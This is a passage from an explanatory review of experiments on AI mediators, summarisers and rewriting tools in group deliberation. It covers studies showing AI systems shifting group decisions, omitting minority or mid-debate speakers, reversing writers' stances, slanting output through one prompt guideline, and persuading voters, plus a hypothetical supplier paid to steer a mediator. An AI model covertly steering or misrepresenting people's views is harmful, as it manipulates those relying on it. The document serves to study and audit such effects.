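The result is less secure than it looks. As in the Yale experiment, the members of a group were not independent of one another, and the researchers do not say whether they applied Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, to individuals or to groups. If they applied it to individuals, and the members of each group always agreed completely, the true standard error would be √3 times as large and a p-value of exactly 0.001 would rise to about 0.06. That is close to a worst case, since members did not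 always agree and the actual p-values may be far below 0.001.

The falls under the two mediators are also not independent, because both are measured against the same groups without a mediator. Every group saw all nine charities once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women without a mediator. If members of those groups happened to like the charity unusually well, it would seem to lose money under both mediators. The researchers compared only the final divisions of the budget. Members had also divided it before talking, so comparing how much each group's division changed would remove much of this chance difference.

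There is some sign of a shift in a smaller study by the same researchers, in which 68 groups used mediators built on three models. Groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without a mediator did. But all 68 groups had a mediator, so the groups without one must have come from the main study, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

### Why repeating a proposal might matter

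A transcript from the smaller study shows how a summary could move a group. Three people had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One wanted 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but was happy to change. Gemini's next message set out both proposals, and the first person replied that 50% each would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether everyone was comfortable with giving the orphans nothing, and offered a "smaller symbolic percentage" as the alternative. All three accepted, and Gemini announced the result with more than two minutes left.

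Nobody complained, and three people who preferred animals might have reached the same result on their own. But the group voted on the most extreme proposal, which came from someone who was not attached to it. Parisi and colleagues suspect that this kind of anchoring explains the shifts, which were larger for charities on which groups without a mediator varied most.

That pattern is weak evidence, because averages of more variable figures also differ more by chance. Repeating extreme proposals could explain a charity's smaller share only if the extreme proposals for that charity tended to be low. The researchers noticed this repetition particularly in the summarising mediators, but the Global Fund for Women lost more under the principles-based one. That mediator most often stepped in when a group had agreed without giving reasons, usually to check whether the agreement was real. Perhaps support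 for the charity was harder to put into words in five minutes. An experiment with a mediator that never repeated a figure could help distinguish between these explanations.

Some mediators went well beyond repetition. In another transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini opened by offering three ready-made divisions, which it labelled as equal, meeting urgent need, and favouring prevention and the long term. The "urgent need" option gave half the money to humanitarian aid in Sudan. One member chose it by its letter. The mediator had been instructed only to help reach an exact division, so the options and their flattering labels came from the model.

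### Feeling included

Participants preferred having a mediator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Reasons of this kind came from 90 participants who liked the summarising mediator best and 106 who liked the principles-based one best. People who preferred no mediator did not mention inclusion.

The other measures did not support these impressions. After each round, participants rated how heard they felt, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a mediator and 4.4 with either one. With a mediator, the number of messages varied about as much between members as it did without one, and each group sent about one fewer message per round. The summarising mediator wrote 186 words in a typical round, while the three members together wrote 128.

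Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". This may be slightly unfair, because message counts don't show whose points the group took up. A mediator can include people without getting them to type more, as the town committee's did when it repeated the fifth member's only remark. But the mismatch is still a warning to organisers who rely on satisfaction surveys, because participants liked the mediators under which the charity's share fell.

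### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The experiment that did most to establish the field took a different approach, in which the members of a group never talk to each other directly. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The machine works like a mediator who meets each party in private before proposing a text:

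1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The machine drafts many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them and holds its simulated election. The counting rule prevents several nearly identical statements from splitting the vote.
3. Members rank the statements that the machine returns, and privately criticise the winner.
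4. The machine writes new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those as well.

One model wrote the statements and another predicted the rankings. Both were versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, further trained on data from earlier participants. The system was designed to write statements that members would endorse, although nobody told it to favour a policy.

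In 75 groups, the researchers gave a sixth participant some training as a mediator and promised a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups had no round of criticism, so the comparison tested only the drafting part of a mediator's job.

The machine also changed opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their agreement did not change. The statements therefore seem to have increased agreement, which reading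 other people's opinions alone did not.

A human mediator may have a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. If that finding holds up, the influence comes from giving a group a well-drafted text to respond to, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

When groups began with a disagreement, members moved, on average, towards the majority. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. The statements still reflected the minority's opinions. On average 29% of a group was in the minority, and by the researchers' measure the first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29%. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave them 36%, more than the minority's share of the group.

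A drift towards whichever side is ahead does not necessarily favour any one policy across many groups, and neither does closing discussions early. The drift would become steering if most groups started with a majority for the same policy.

### Shifts shared by many groups

Tessler and colleagues could look for a common direction in how opinions changed only where many groups discussed the same questions. Groups did so in a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023, with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five.

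| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of a shift was strongest for prisons and asylum. Opinion on Brexit did not change, and opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, which could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, but the shift on asylum turned a minority into a narrow majority, which could have reversed the result of a binding vote.

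The study compared participants' views with their own views before they took part. No other groups discussed the nine questions without the machine, so the shifts could have come from the opinions that members wrote, from the effort of thinking about the question, or from the machine. Support rose for both national pride and asylum seekers, which does not suggest a simple left-wing or right-wing slant, but a model can lean different ways on different topics.

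To check for bias, the researchers used software that rates how strongly a text disagrees or agrees with a position. For each discussion, they counted how many of the machine's statements were further towards agreeing than the group's median opinion. They then tested whether more members moved towards agreeing when more of the statements leaned that way, as one would expect if the machine's slant had caused the shifts.

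The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (b = 0.11, standard error 0.07, P = 0.152). A rough 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.07 = −0.03 to 0.25

This range includes zero, but also an association more than twice as strong as the estimate. If both quantities are proportions, as the researchers' description suggests, then at the upper end, a group whose statements all leaned towards agreeing would have 25 percentage points more members moving that way than a group with no such statements. That difference is twice the whole shift on asylum. The researchers did not detect such a bias in the AI, but this does not establish the claim in the study's summary that bias did not cause the shifts.

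The test could also miss some kinds of slant. The software's placement of members' own opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions those members reported, which is good for a measure of this kind but leaves a lot of error. Random error in measuring the statements' lean makes a real association look weaker. And because the test relies on differences between discussions, it could not detect the effect of a lean towards easier asylum that was equally strong in every group. A better test would randomly assign some groups to discuss the same nine questions with the machine and others to exchange opinions without it.

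### Better decisions or more agreement?

When an AI mediator consistently shifts groups' decisions in one direction, the shift is easier to judge if one option is known to be best. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, an AI facilitator that had no information about which candidate was best raised the share of groups unanimously choosing that candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%.

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 read the chat after each new message and scored, from 0 to 100, how helpful a summary, a nudge or a counterargument would be. If the highest score was above 70, another copy wrote the message. When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed which member held private information on which topics, so it could direct questions about teaching or research funding to the right person. Most real mediators would lack this advantage.

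A group's vote counted as correct only if it was unanimous, so the facilitator could raise the score either by improving members' judgement or by getting more groups to agree. Readers can calculate how many groups agreed from the paper's odds ratios for unanimity, which are 4.11 and 4.75.

| Final votes | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
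| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, the proportion that chose correctly hardly changed. It was 65% without a facilitator (15 of 23), 70% with private messages (26 of 37) and 68% with messages to the group (26 of 38). If it had stayed at 65% while unanimity rose, about 24 or 25 groups in each AI condition would have been correct. Greater unanimity can therefore account for nine or ten of the 11 extra correct groups in each condition.

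The gain is still real. With private messages, 14 more groups were unanimous than without a facilitator, and 11 more were both unanimous and correct. If the facilitator had only pushed divided groups to agree on any candidate, more of them would probably have picked a worse one. But in many of the divided groups, two of the three members may already have voted for the best candidate. If that was true of 11 of the 23 divided groups without a facilitator, and of none of the divided groups with a facilitator, majority voting would have made all three conditions equally accurate. A committee that must be unanimous has more to gain from such a facilitator than one that decides by majority.

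The transcripts give some support to both explanations. Groups that received shared messages mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups that received private messages mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they were correct as often as the groups that received shared messages. Córdova and colleagues also examined groups in which no member had seen enough facts to single out the best candidate. Six of the 11 such groups with a facilitator chose that candidate unanimously, compared with one of the eight without. Better information cannot easily explain this difference, though the numbers are tiny.

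### More facts, the same choice

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* reports a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Its 281 groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice given all the facts, but the facts each member received made Myloria look better. Groups had either no help, a single message encouraging them to share information, a sixth participant as a facilitator, or a facilitator built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Neither type of facilitator received any facts about the cities.

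The AI facilitator got people to share more information. Groups that used it mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. One reason may be that the AI addressed members by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% of human facilitators' messages. Some participants found this helpful, and others felt singled out.

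The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron won in 31% of groups without help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. These differences could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups using the AI and 70 without help, the rough 95% interval for the AI's effect is a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 7. The experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but a gain as large as the 24 points in the hiring experiment is very unlikely in this setting.

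The AI-facilitated groups went wrong after they had shared the facts. If they had added up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Their actual choices depended more on what members had heard about Myloria, the city everyone had preferred at first. The facilitator's instructions covered collecting and organising information but not challenging a favourite.

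Several differences might explain why the two experiments disagree. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so one person in every group began by favouring the right candidate. GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o, and it intervened when it judged that a message would help, whereas the GPT-4o facilitator posted every 90 seconds. In 254 of the 281 groups choosing a city, all the members reported the same decision, so a facilitator could not raise those groups' scores by increasing agreement, which seems to explain most of the gain in the hiring experiment.

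### Mediators that speak up for the minority

Some designers have a mediator represent views that the group might ignore. Like a devil's advocate, such a mediator helps whichever option is behind. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 96 people in 24 groups in South Korea, in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. In each group of four, they randomly made three people seniors and one a junior who disagreed with them. The groups made workplace decisions, such as which employee to promote to team leader.

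In one condition, the AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In another, the junior could also send objections to the AI in private. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with arguments it had made up. This design deliberately hides the junior's influence. It protects the junior from retaliation, but the seniors cannot tell when they are arguing with a colleague.

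*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that juniors were more satisfied and felt less isolated when the AI made its own counterarguments. The private channel, through which the AI presented juniors' views as its own, led them to take part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Seniors tended to dismiss the AI's messages because they didn't come from a person, so juniors watched the group ignore their views.

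Decisions matched what the seniors wanted in 80% of cases across all conditions, and Lee and Lee infer that neither form of support was enough to change outcomes. They may be right, but a single figure for all conditions doesn't show whether the juniors won more often in some of them. Three of the four members were on the seniors' side, so that side would win most decisions under almost any arrangement. With 24 groups making two decisions each, the study was also unlikely to detect anything but a large change. It is better evidence of how the juniors felt than of whether the AI could change a decision.

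In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI mediator that adds missing views with one that looks for common ground. Their "deliberative" AI used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to work out which kind of person was absent from a discussion of climate policy, then argued from that person's point of view. Their "supportive" AI summarised the discussion, pointed out what members shared and suggested compromises. With the supportive AI, two of four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate.

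A summary of common ground starts from what most members have already said, so it could plausibly strengthen the leading view, much as majorities tended to grow with the Habermas Machine. But the experiment had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course. It also had no groups without an AI for comparison, and like-minded groups often become more extreme on their own. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

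### What each experiment compared

Of these experiments, only the charity study compared groups with and without a mediator on options that had no correct answer, and reported which options gained or lost support. Most of the others measured whether groups agreed, whether they found the best answer, or whether the majority grew. A mediator could do well on all of these measures and still steer groups toward one policy. Most of the models tested are also old, and newer ones may behave differently, so a council would need to test the mediator it planned to use before relying on any of these results.

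| Study | Baseline | Was direction measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | No mediator | Yes, for each charity, in an exploratory analysis |
| Tessler and colleagues, main experiments | Reading others' opinions, or statements by human mediators | Only towards the majority or minority |
| Tessler and colleagues, citizens' assembly | The same people beforehand | Yes, on nine questions, but with no groups that lacked the machine |
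| Córdova and colleagues | No facilitator | Yes, towards the best candidate |
| *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | No facilitator, a single message, or an untrained human | Yes, towards the best city |
| Lee and Lee | No AI | Only whether the seniors prevailed, with all conditions combined |
| Xia and colleagues | A different AI mediator | Only towards or away from each group's first leaning |

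## How AI summaries and rewrites shift opinions

Members of a group can usually tell when a mediator interrupts them or changes the subject, but they have more trouble telling what a summary has left out. The five people on the town committee could check by scrolling back through their chat. But if a council asks 1,000 residents for written comments, hardly anyone will read them all, and a proposal missing from the summary may drop out of the discussion before anyone has argued against it. In the charity experiment, the mediators made outlying proposals more prominent by repeating them. A model condensing hundreds of comments is more likely to leave such proposals out.

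### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected comments from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as refugees, health insurance and tipping. Eighteen AI models summarised the comments, between 10 and 300 at a time. To measure how well a summary represented each person, the researchers had another 4,500 people write their opinion and then rate a summary. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, from 0 to 1, how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary.

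Software then picked out the comments that differed most in meaning from the rest. On average, the summaries represented these minority comments less well than the others, by 0.036 points, which is equivalent to about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used. When the researchers picked the same number of comments at random, the gap was 0.001. The gap for minority comments was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so a council could not have avoided it by choosing a different model.

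In a second test, 1,000 new participants answered each of two questions and said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries were worse at representing participants who thought they held a minority opinion, by up to 0.08, or about 0.6 of a point on the raters' scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02.

Minorities may have received their fair share of the summaries despite these gaps. If 5% of residents want to fund the youth club and the summary gives the club 5% of its space, the club's supporters may still feel less well represented than the roads supporters, whose case fills half the page. The scores also come from a model whose ratings correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and it may score unusual comments lower whatever the summary contains. The second test is less affected by this problem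 because people classified themselves, although many people misjudge what most others think.

A more direct test would compare a minority's share of the summary with its share of the comments. On a similar measure, the Habermas Machine's statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group after members had criticised a draft. Participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues had no chance to criticise a draft. A council could offer residents a similar chance by sending its draft summary to those whose comments were most unusual and asking what was missing.

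### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent trend from the top of the list to the bottom. They concluded that order was not a major source of bias. Yet they write in their abstract that summaries can also depend on the order of the comments, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats that claim.

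Order mattered much more in a study of parliamentary speeches. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. They needed a new way to score the summaries because ordinary measures hardly penalise leaving someone out. In a made-up debate between three people, a summary that omitted one speaker scored 0.71 on one common measure, while a fair paraphrase of all three scored 0.62.

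The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. They had another model extract everything the summary attributed to that speaker, then measured how closely the extracted text matched the original speech. If the summary omitted a speaker, that speaker's score was zero. Three experts checked a sample of 30 extractions and judged 96% of them accurate.

Summaries by the two Claude models covered early speakers best, while those by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured speakers near the end and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers most evenly. The researchers' regression results imply the following scores for a speaker at three points in a debate.

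| Model and method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, in one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, in one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, but having them work in stages did. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals. It then combined the material under each heading before writing the final summary. With Claude Sonnet 4, this made coverage more even, although part of the improvement came from covering the first speakers less well.

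Neglecting the middle of a debate does not in itself favour any policy, but it would steer the deliberation if supporters of one policy usually spoke first, as might happen in a parliament that calls the largest parties first.

Two other gaps remained when the models worked in stages. Summaries by the Claude models, and by Phi-4 once it worked in stages, represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mostly because they left out more of what the other parties said rather than misreporting it. Summaries also represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. This language gap may partly reflect the scoring software, which is less reliable in those languages.

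The party gap is closer to steering, because it ran in the same direction across many debates. But Cunningham and colleagues adjusted for when people spoke, not how they spoke. If left-of-centre politicians made more concrete proposals in those years, a summariser with no political leaning would have had more to report from them. Swapping the party labels on the same speeches would show whether the labels affected the summaries.

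### Slanted summaries and their readers

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries from web browsers with built-in AI were mostly accurate and less politically slanted than the original articles. But on Israel and the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning articles shifted towards neutral in the summary, compared with 33% of right-leaning ones. If a reader started with 100 articles of each kind and the rest kept their slant, 55 left-leaning and 67 right-leaning summaries would remain. The whole collection could therefore move to the right even if each summary looked fairer than its source. The pattern was similar but weaker for guns, religion and the economy.

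In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of something under public debate. People who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its position than people who saw none. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. The researchers slanted the summaries on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary summary would move readers.

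### Rewrites that change the message

AI tools also rewrite what individuals say. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts, and a mediator might tidy up a slow typist's remarks before the group sees them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help changes the opinions people express. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and made ordinary requests, such as to make a post more engaging or turn an argument into a post. They told the models to keep the writer's voice and meaning.

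The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using software that compares it with texts people have labelled. Most models shifted most topics in a consistent direction, whereas the changes would have averaged about zero if the models had preserved opinions or made only random errors. Models from different companies usually shifted a topic the same way. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism and abortion and less favourable to atheism. It also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a simple left-wing or right-wing slant cannot explain. Upbeat phrasing might account for some of the shift.

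These averages leave out rewrites that reversed the writer's position, because few people would knowingly publish one. The reversals were also often more common in one direction than the other. The table shows how many there were with Gemma 3 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma 3: against to for | Gemma 3: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
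|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the stance of fewer texts than Gemma 3 on these topics, and its slight bias on atheism was in the opposite direction, so better models may reduce the problem. But Luna still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts supporting it.

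Some reversals happened because the rewrite lost the writer's sarcasm. One post mocked the alarm about melting ice and ended with "#climatechangehoax". Ministral, a small French model, turned it into a sincere expression of alarm about thinning ice that ended with "#ClimateAction". A model that takes sarcasm literally will misrepresent whichever side uses it most, even if its designers never thought about climate policy. Similarly, the imagined mediator helps youth clubs by restating exact sums.

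No human readers checked the rewrites, which weakens the measurements. The scoring software placed about 87% of the original social media posts on the correct side, but it may score a polished, cheerful tone as support. The scores moved as expected when the researchers told Gemma 3 to support liberal or conservative views, so the software can detect differences in opinion. It could still score every AI rewrite somewhat too high or too low.

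Asking a model for its opinion is a poor substitute for testing its rewrites. The more a model's answers supported a position, the further its rewrites tended to shift posts towards it, but the correlation was only 0.41. Models whose answers favoured atheism still tended to shift other people's posts against it.

### Why the writer's approval is a weak safeguard

A mediator could ask members to approve its version of their remarks before posting it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested a similar safeguard, using human readers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. One of three leading models of 2025 wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's own text, bullet points or numerical rating. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected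 their opinion, but they changed only 23% of these texts, mostly with small edits. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but many approved texts that did.

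Making both sides sound more extreme is not steering, since it need not help either side. But AI assistance changed how some writers came across much more than others. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually hesitant came across as about 18 points more confident with assistance, while those who already sounded very confident gained fewer than three points. In the town committee, this could help the fifth member, whose short messages the others tend to overlook. It would also change how much weight the others gave to the youth club, perhaps without their knowing why.

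In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions slightly further than paragraphs people had written alone, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, but was not significant where it had changed them little.

Warning writers that AI might make them seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Generating several versions and using a trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by 55%. But writers preferred the AI's text 49% of the time with this correction, compared with 59% without it, because the chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident. A supplier that judges its mediator by user satisfaction would have a reason to leave the correction out.

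Rewriting does not always make opinions stronger. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. A model may exaggerate a position the writer supplies but avoid taking one when the writer leaves more of the work to it. In a separate test, models changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

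### How small shifts can add up

One rewritten post barely changes a debate, but people respond to what they read, and the AI then rewrites their responses. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this feedback loop with a mathematical model adapted from one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in the Journal of Mathematical Sociology in 1990.

Each person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1. In every round, that person's new opinion is a mixture of the starting opinion and the opinions that other people seem to hold:

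xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, the weight that person keeps on the starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that i gives to person j, and these shares add up to 1. The function f represents the AI, which turns the opinion j actually holds into the one that others read. In the simplest version of the model,

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it passes on unchanged. The AI pulls every other opinion towards ν with strength 1 − m, so it would change nothing if m were 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who always holds opinion ν and influences everybody.

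Suppose the council runs an online forum that rewrites every post about its budget. An opinion of 0 means spending everything on the library, and 1 means spending everything on roads. The residents start with an average of 0.45, slightly on the library's side. Their stubbornness λ is 0.2, m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7. If the AI rewrote everyone's opening post, the average opinion expressed would rise by

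(1 − m)(ν − 0.45) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. In the first round, residents read posts that average 0.50, and because they keep some weight on their starting opinions, their own average moves to 0.49. They write new posts from there. The AI raises the average of those posts to 0.53, and the residents move to about 0.52, which is already on the roads side of the midpoint. The average keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps until it settles. The total shift is the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

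(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.8 / 0.36 ≈ 2.2

The average therefore rises from 0.45, where it would have stayed without the AI, and settles near 0.56. The town had leaned slightly towards the library and now leans slightly towards roads, although no single rewrite changed much.

The effect is smaller when residents hold on to their starting opinions. If they gave those opinions a weight of 0.5, the factor would be about 0.83 and the average would settle at 0.49, still on the library's side. With almost no weight on starting opinions, the average would end up close to 0.7 wherever it started. The shift is larger than the one-off bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ.

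The AI in this model pulls opinion towards a point, so the option it favours depends on where a town starts. With the same settings, a town that started at 0.9 would settle near 0.81, and the AI would have helped the library there. An average over many towns could therefore hide the effect.

The formula for the average depends on the strong assumptions that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI rewrites every post, and that the influence matrix W is doubly stochastic. Doubly stochastic means that the attention each person gives adds up to 1, and so does the attention each person receives. Everyone therefore has the same overall influence, which would not be true in a town where everybody reads one popular councillor's posts. The model also assumes that people respond to a rewritten post exactly as they would to a sincere one. If they learned to discount the enthusiasm in AI-rewritten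 posts, the effect would shrink.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. They used the real connections among about 81,000 Twitter users, let stubbornness vary, and applied Gemma 3's measured shifts to only some users' posts. On abortion, the simulated population began slightly opposed on average and stayed opposed without the AI, but the average became more favourable as more users adopted it. With 60% adoption, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is the largest ratio from many combinations of settings, and a ratio can be high simply because the one-off bias is close to zero.

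The simulations used real connections between users, but the researchers made up the users' opinions and stubbornness. Nobody has yet observed a population's opinions drifting in this way. The effect also builds up over time, so a committee that meets once and exchanges two rounds of messages would experience only the start of it, while a forum that runs for months could come much closer to the final average.

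### One line in a prompt

A company's instructions to a model can slant its output on a topic, even when they do not mention that topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example on X (formerly Twitter). Its "Explain this post" button prompts Grok, xAI's model, to write three short points of background on another user's post. Because X has published the instructions, the researchers could reproduce the feature and test each part.

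The researchers asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, which produced 1,170 points of background. Another AI model labelled each point pro-choice, neutral or pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the points supported the post and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

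The pro-life posts might have contained more claims that background facts could support, so this difference alone does not prove that Grok's instructions were slanted. The researchers removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time and compared the results for the same posts. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is slang praise for stating an opinion without caring who objects.) Including this guideline increased the gap by about 20 points, and without it the remaining difference was not statistically significant. It was the only guideline that significantly increased both this gap and a smaller one, Grok's tendency to contradict pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones.

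The guideline calls for objectivity and does not mention abortion. Grok may have treated pro-choice arguments as the mainstream narrative to challenge, though the experiment did not test this. On a topic where the mainstream leans the other way, the same guideline might produce the opposite slant. The audit covered only one topic, using posts from 2016, so it can't show how the feature affects political discussion on X as a whole.

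A supplier can trace a slant to a particular instruction by testing the instructions one by one. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law probably does not oblige companies to prevent slants of this kind. Most of a mediator's users never see its instructions, but a council could refuse to buy a mediator unless it was given access to them, and then run the same test on its own topics. A supplier that wanted to favour one side could also use the test to find the most effective wording.

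## Intended steering by AI and whether anyone notices

Suppose the paving contractor pays the supplier to make its AI mediator favour roads. How much this matters depends on how much an AI can sway people and whether they notice. Researchers have studied both, but mostly with one person at a time.

### How far a chatbot can move someone

In the largest experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, told 19 models to persuade British adults to adopt a set position on one of 707 political issues. They count 76,977 participants across three experiments, but *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a summary of the version published in Science, gives 42,357. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a 100-point scale of agreement, participants finished 9.4 points closer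 to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Those who disagreed beforehand moved 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5 points.

A single 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 3 points more. A mediator's summary is more like the message than the conversation, so a supplier could steer a group considerably through summaries alone. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, but a committee that votes at the end of its meeting would vote before the effect faded.

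Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Such reluctance would limit what a campaign could achieve, but it would protect committee members less, because they have to read the mediator's messages to follow their own meeting.

People's views of well-known politicians moved less. In a *Nature* study by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who opposed the chatbot's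 candidate reached about 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, said they had changed how they intended to vote. About a third of the American effect lasted a month.

A skilled human opponent may offer little defence against steering by AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

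### Persuasion by weight of facts

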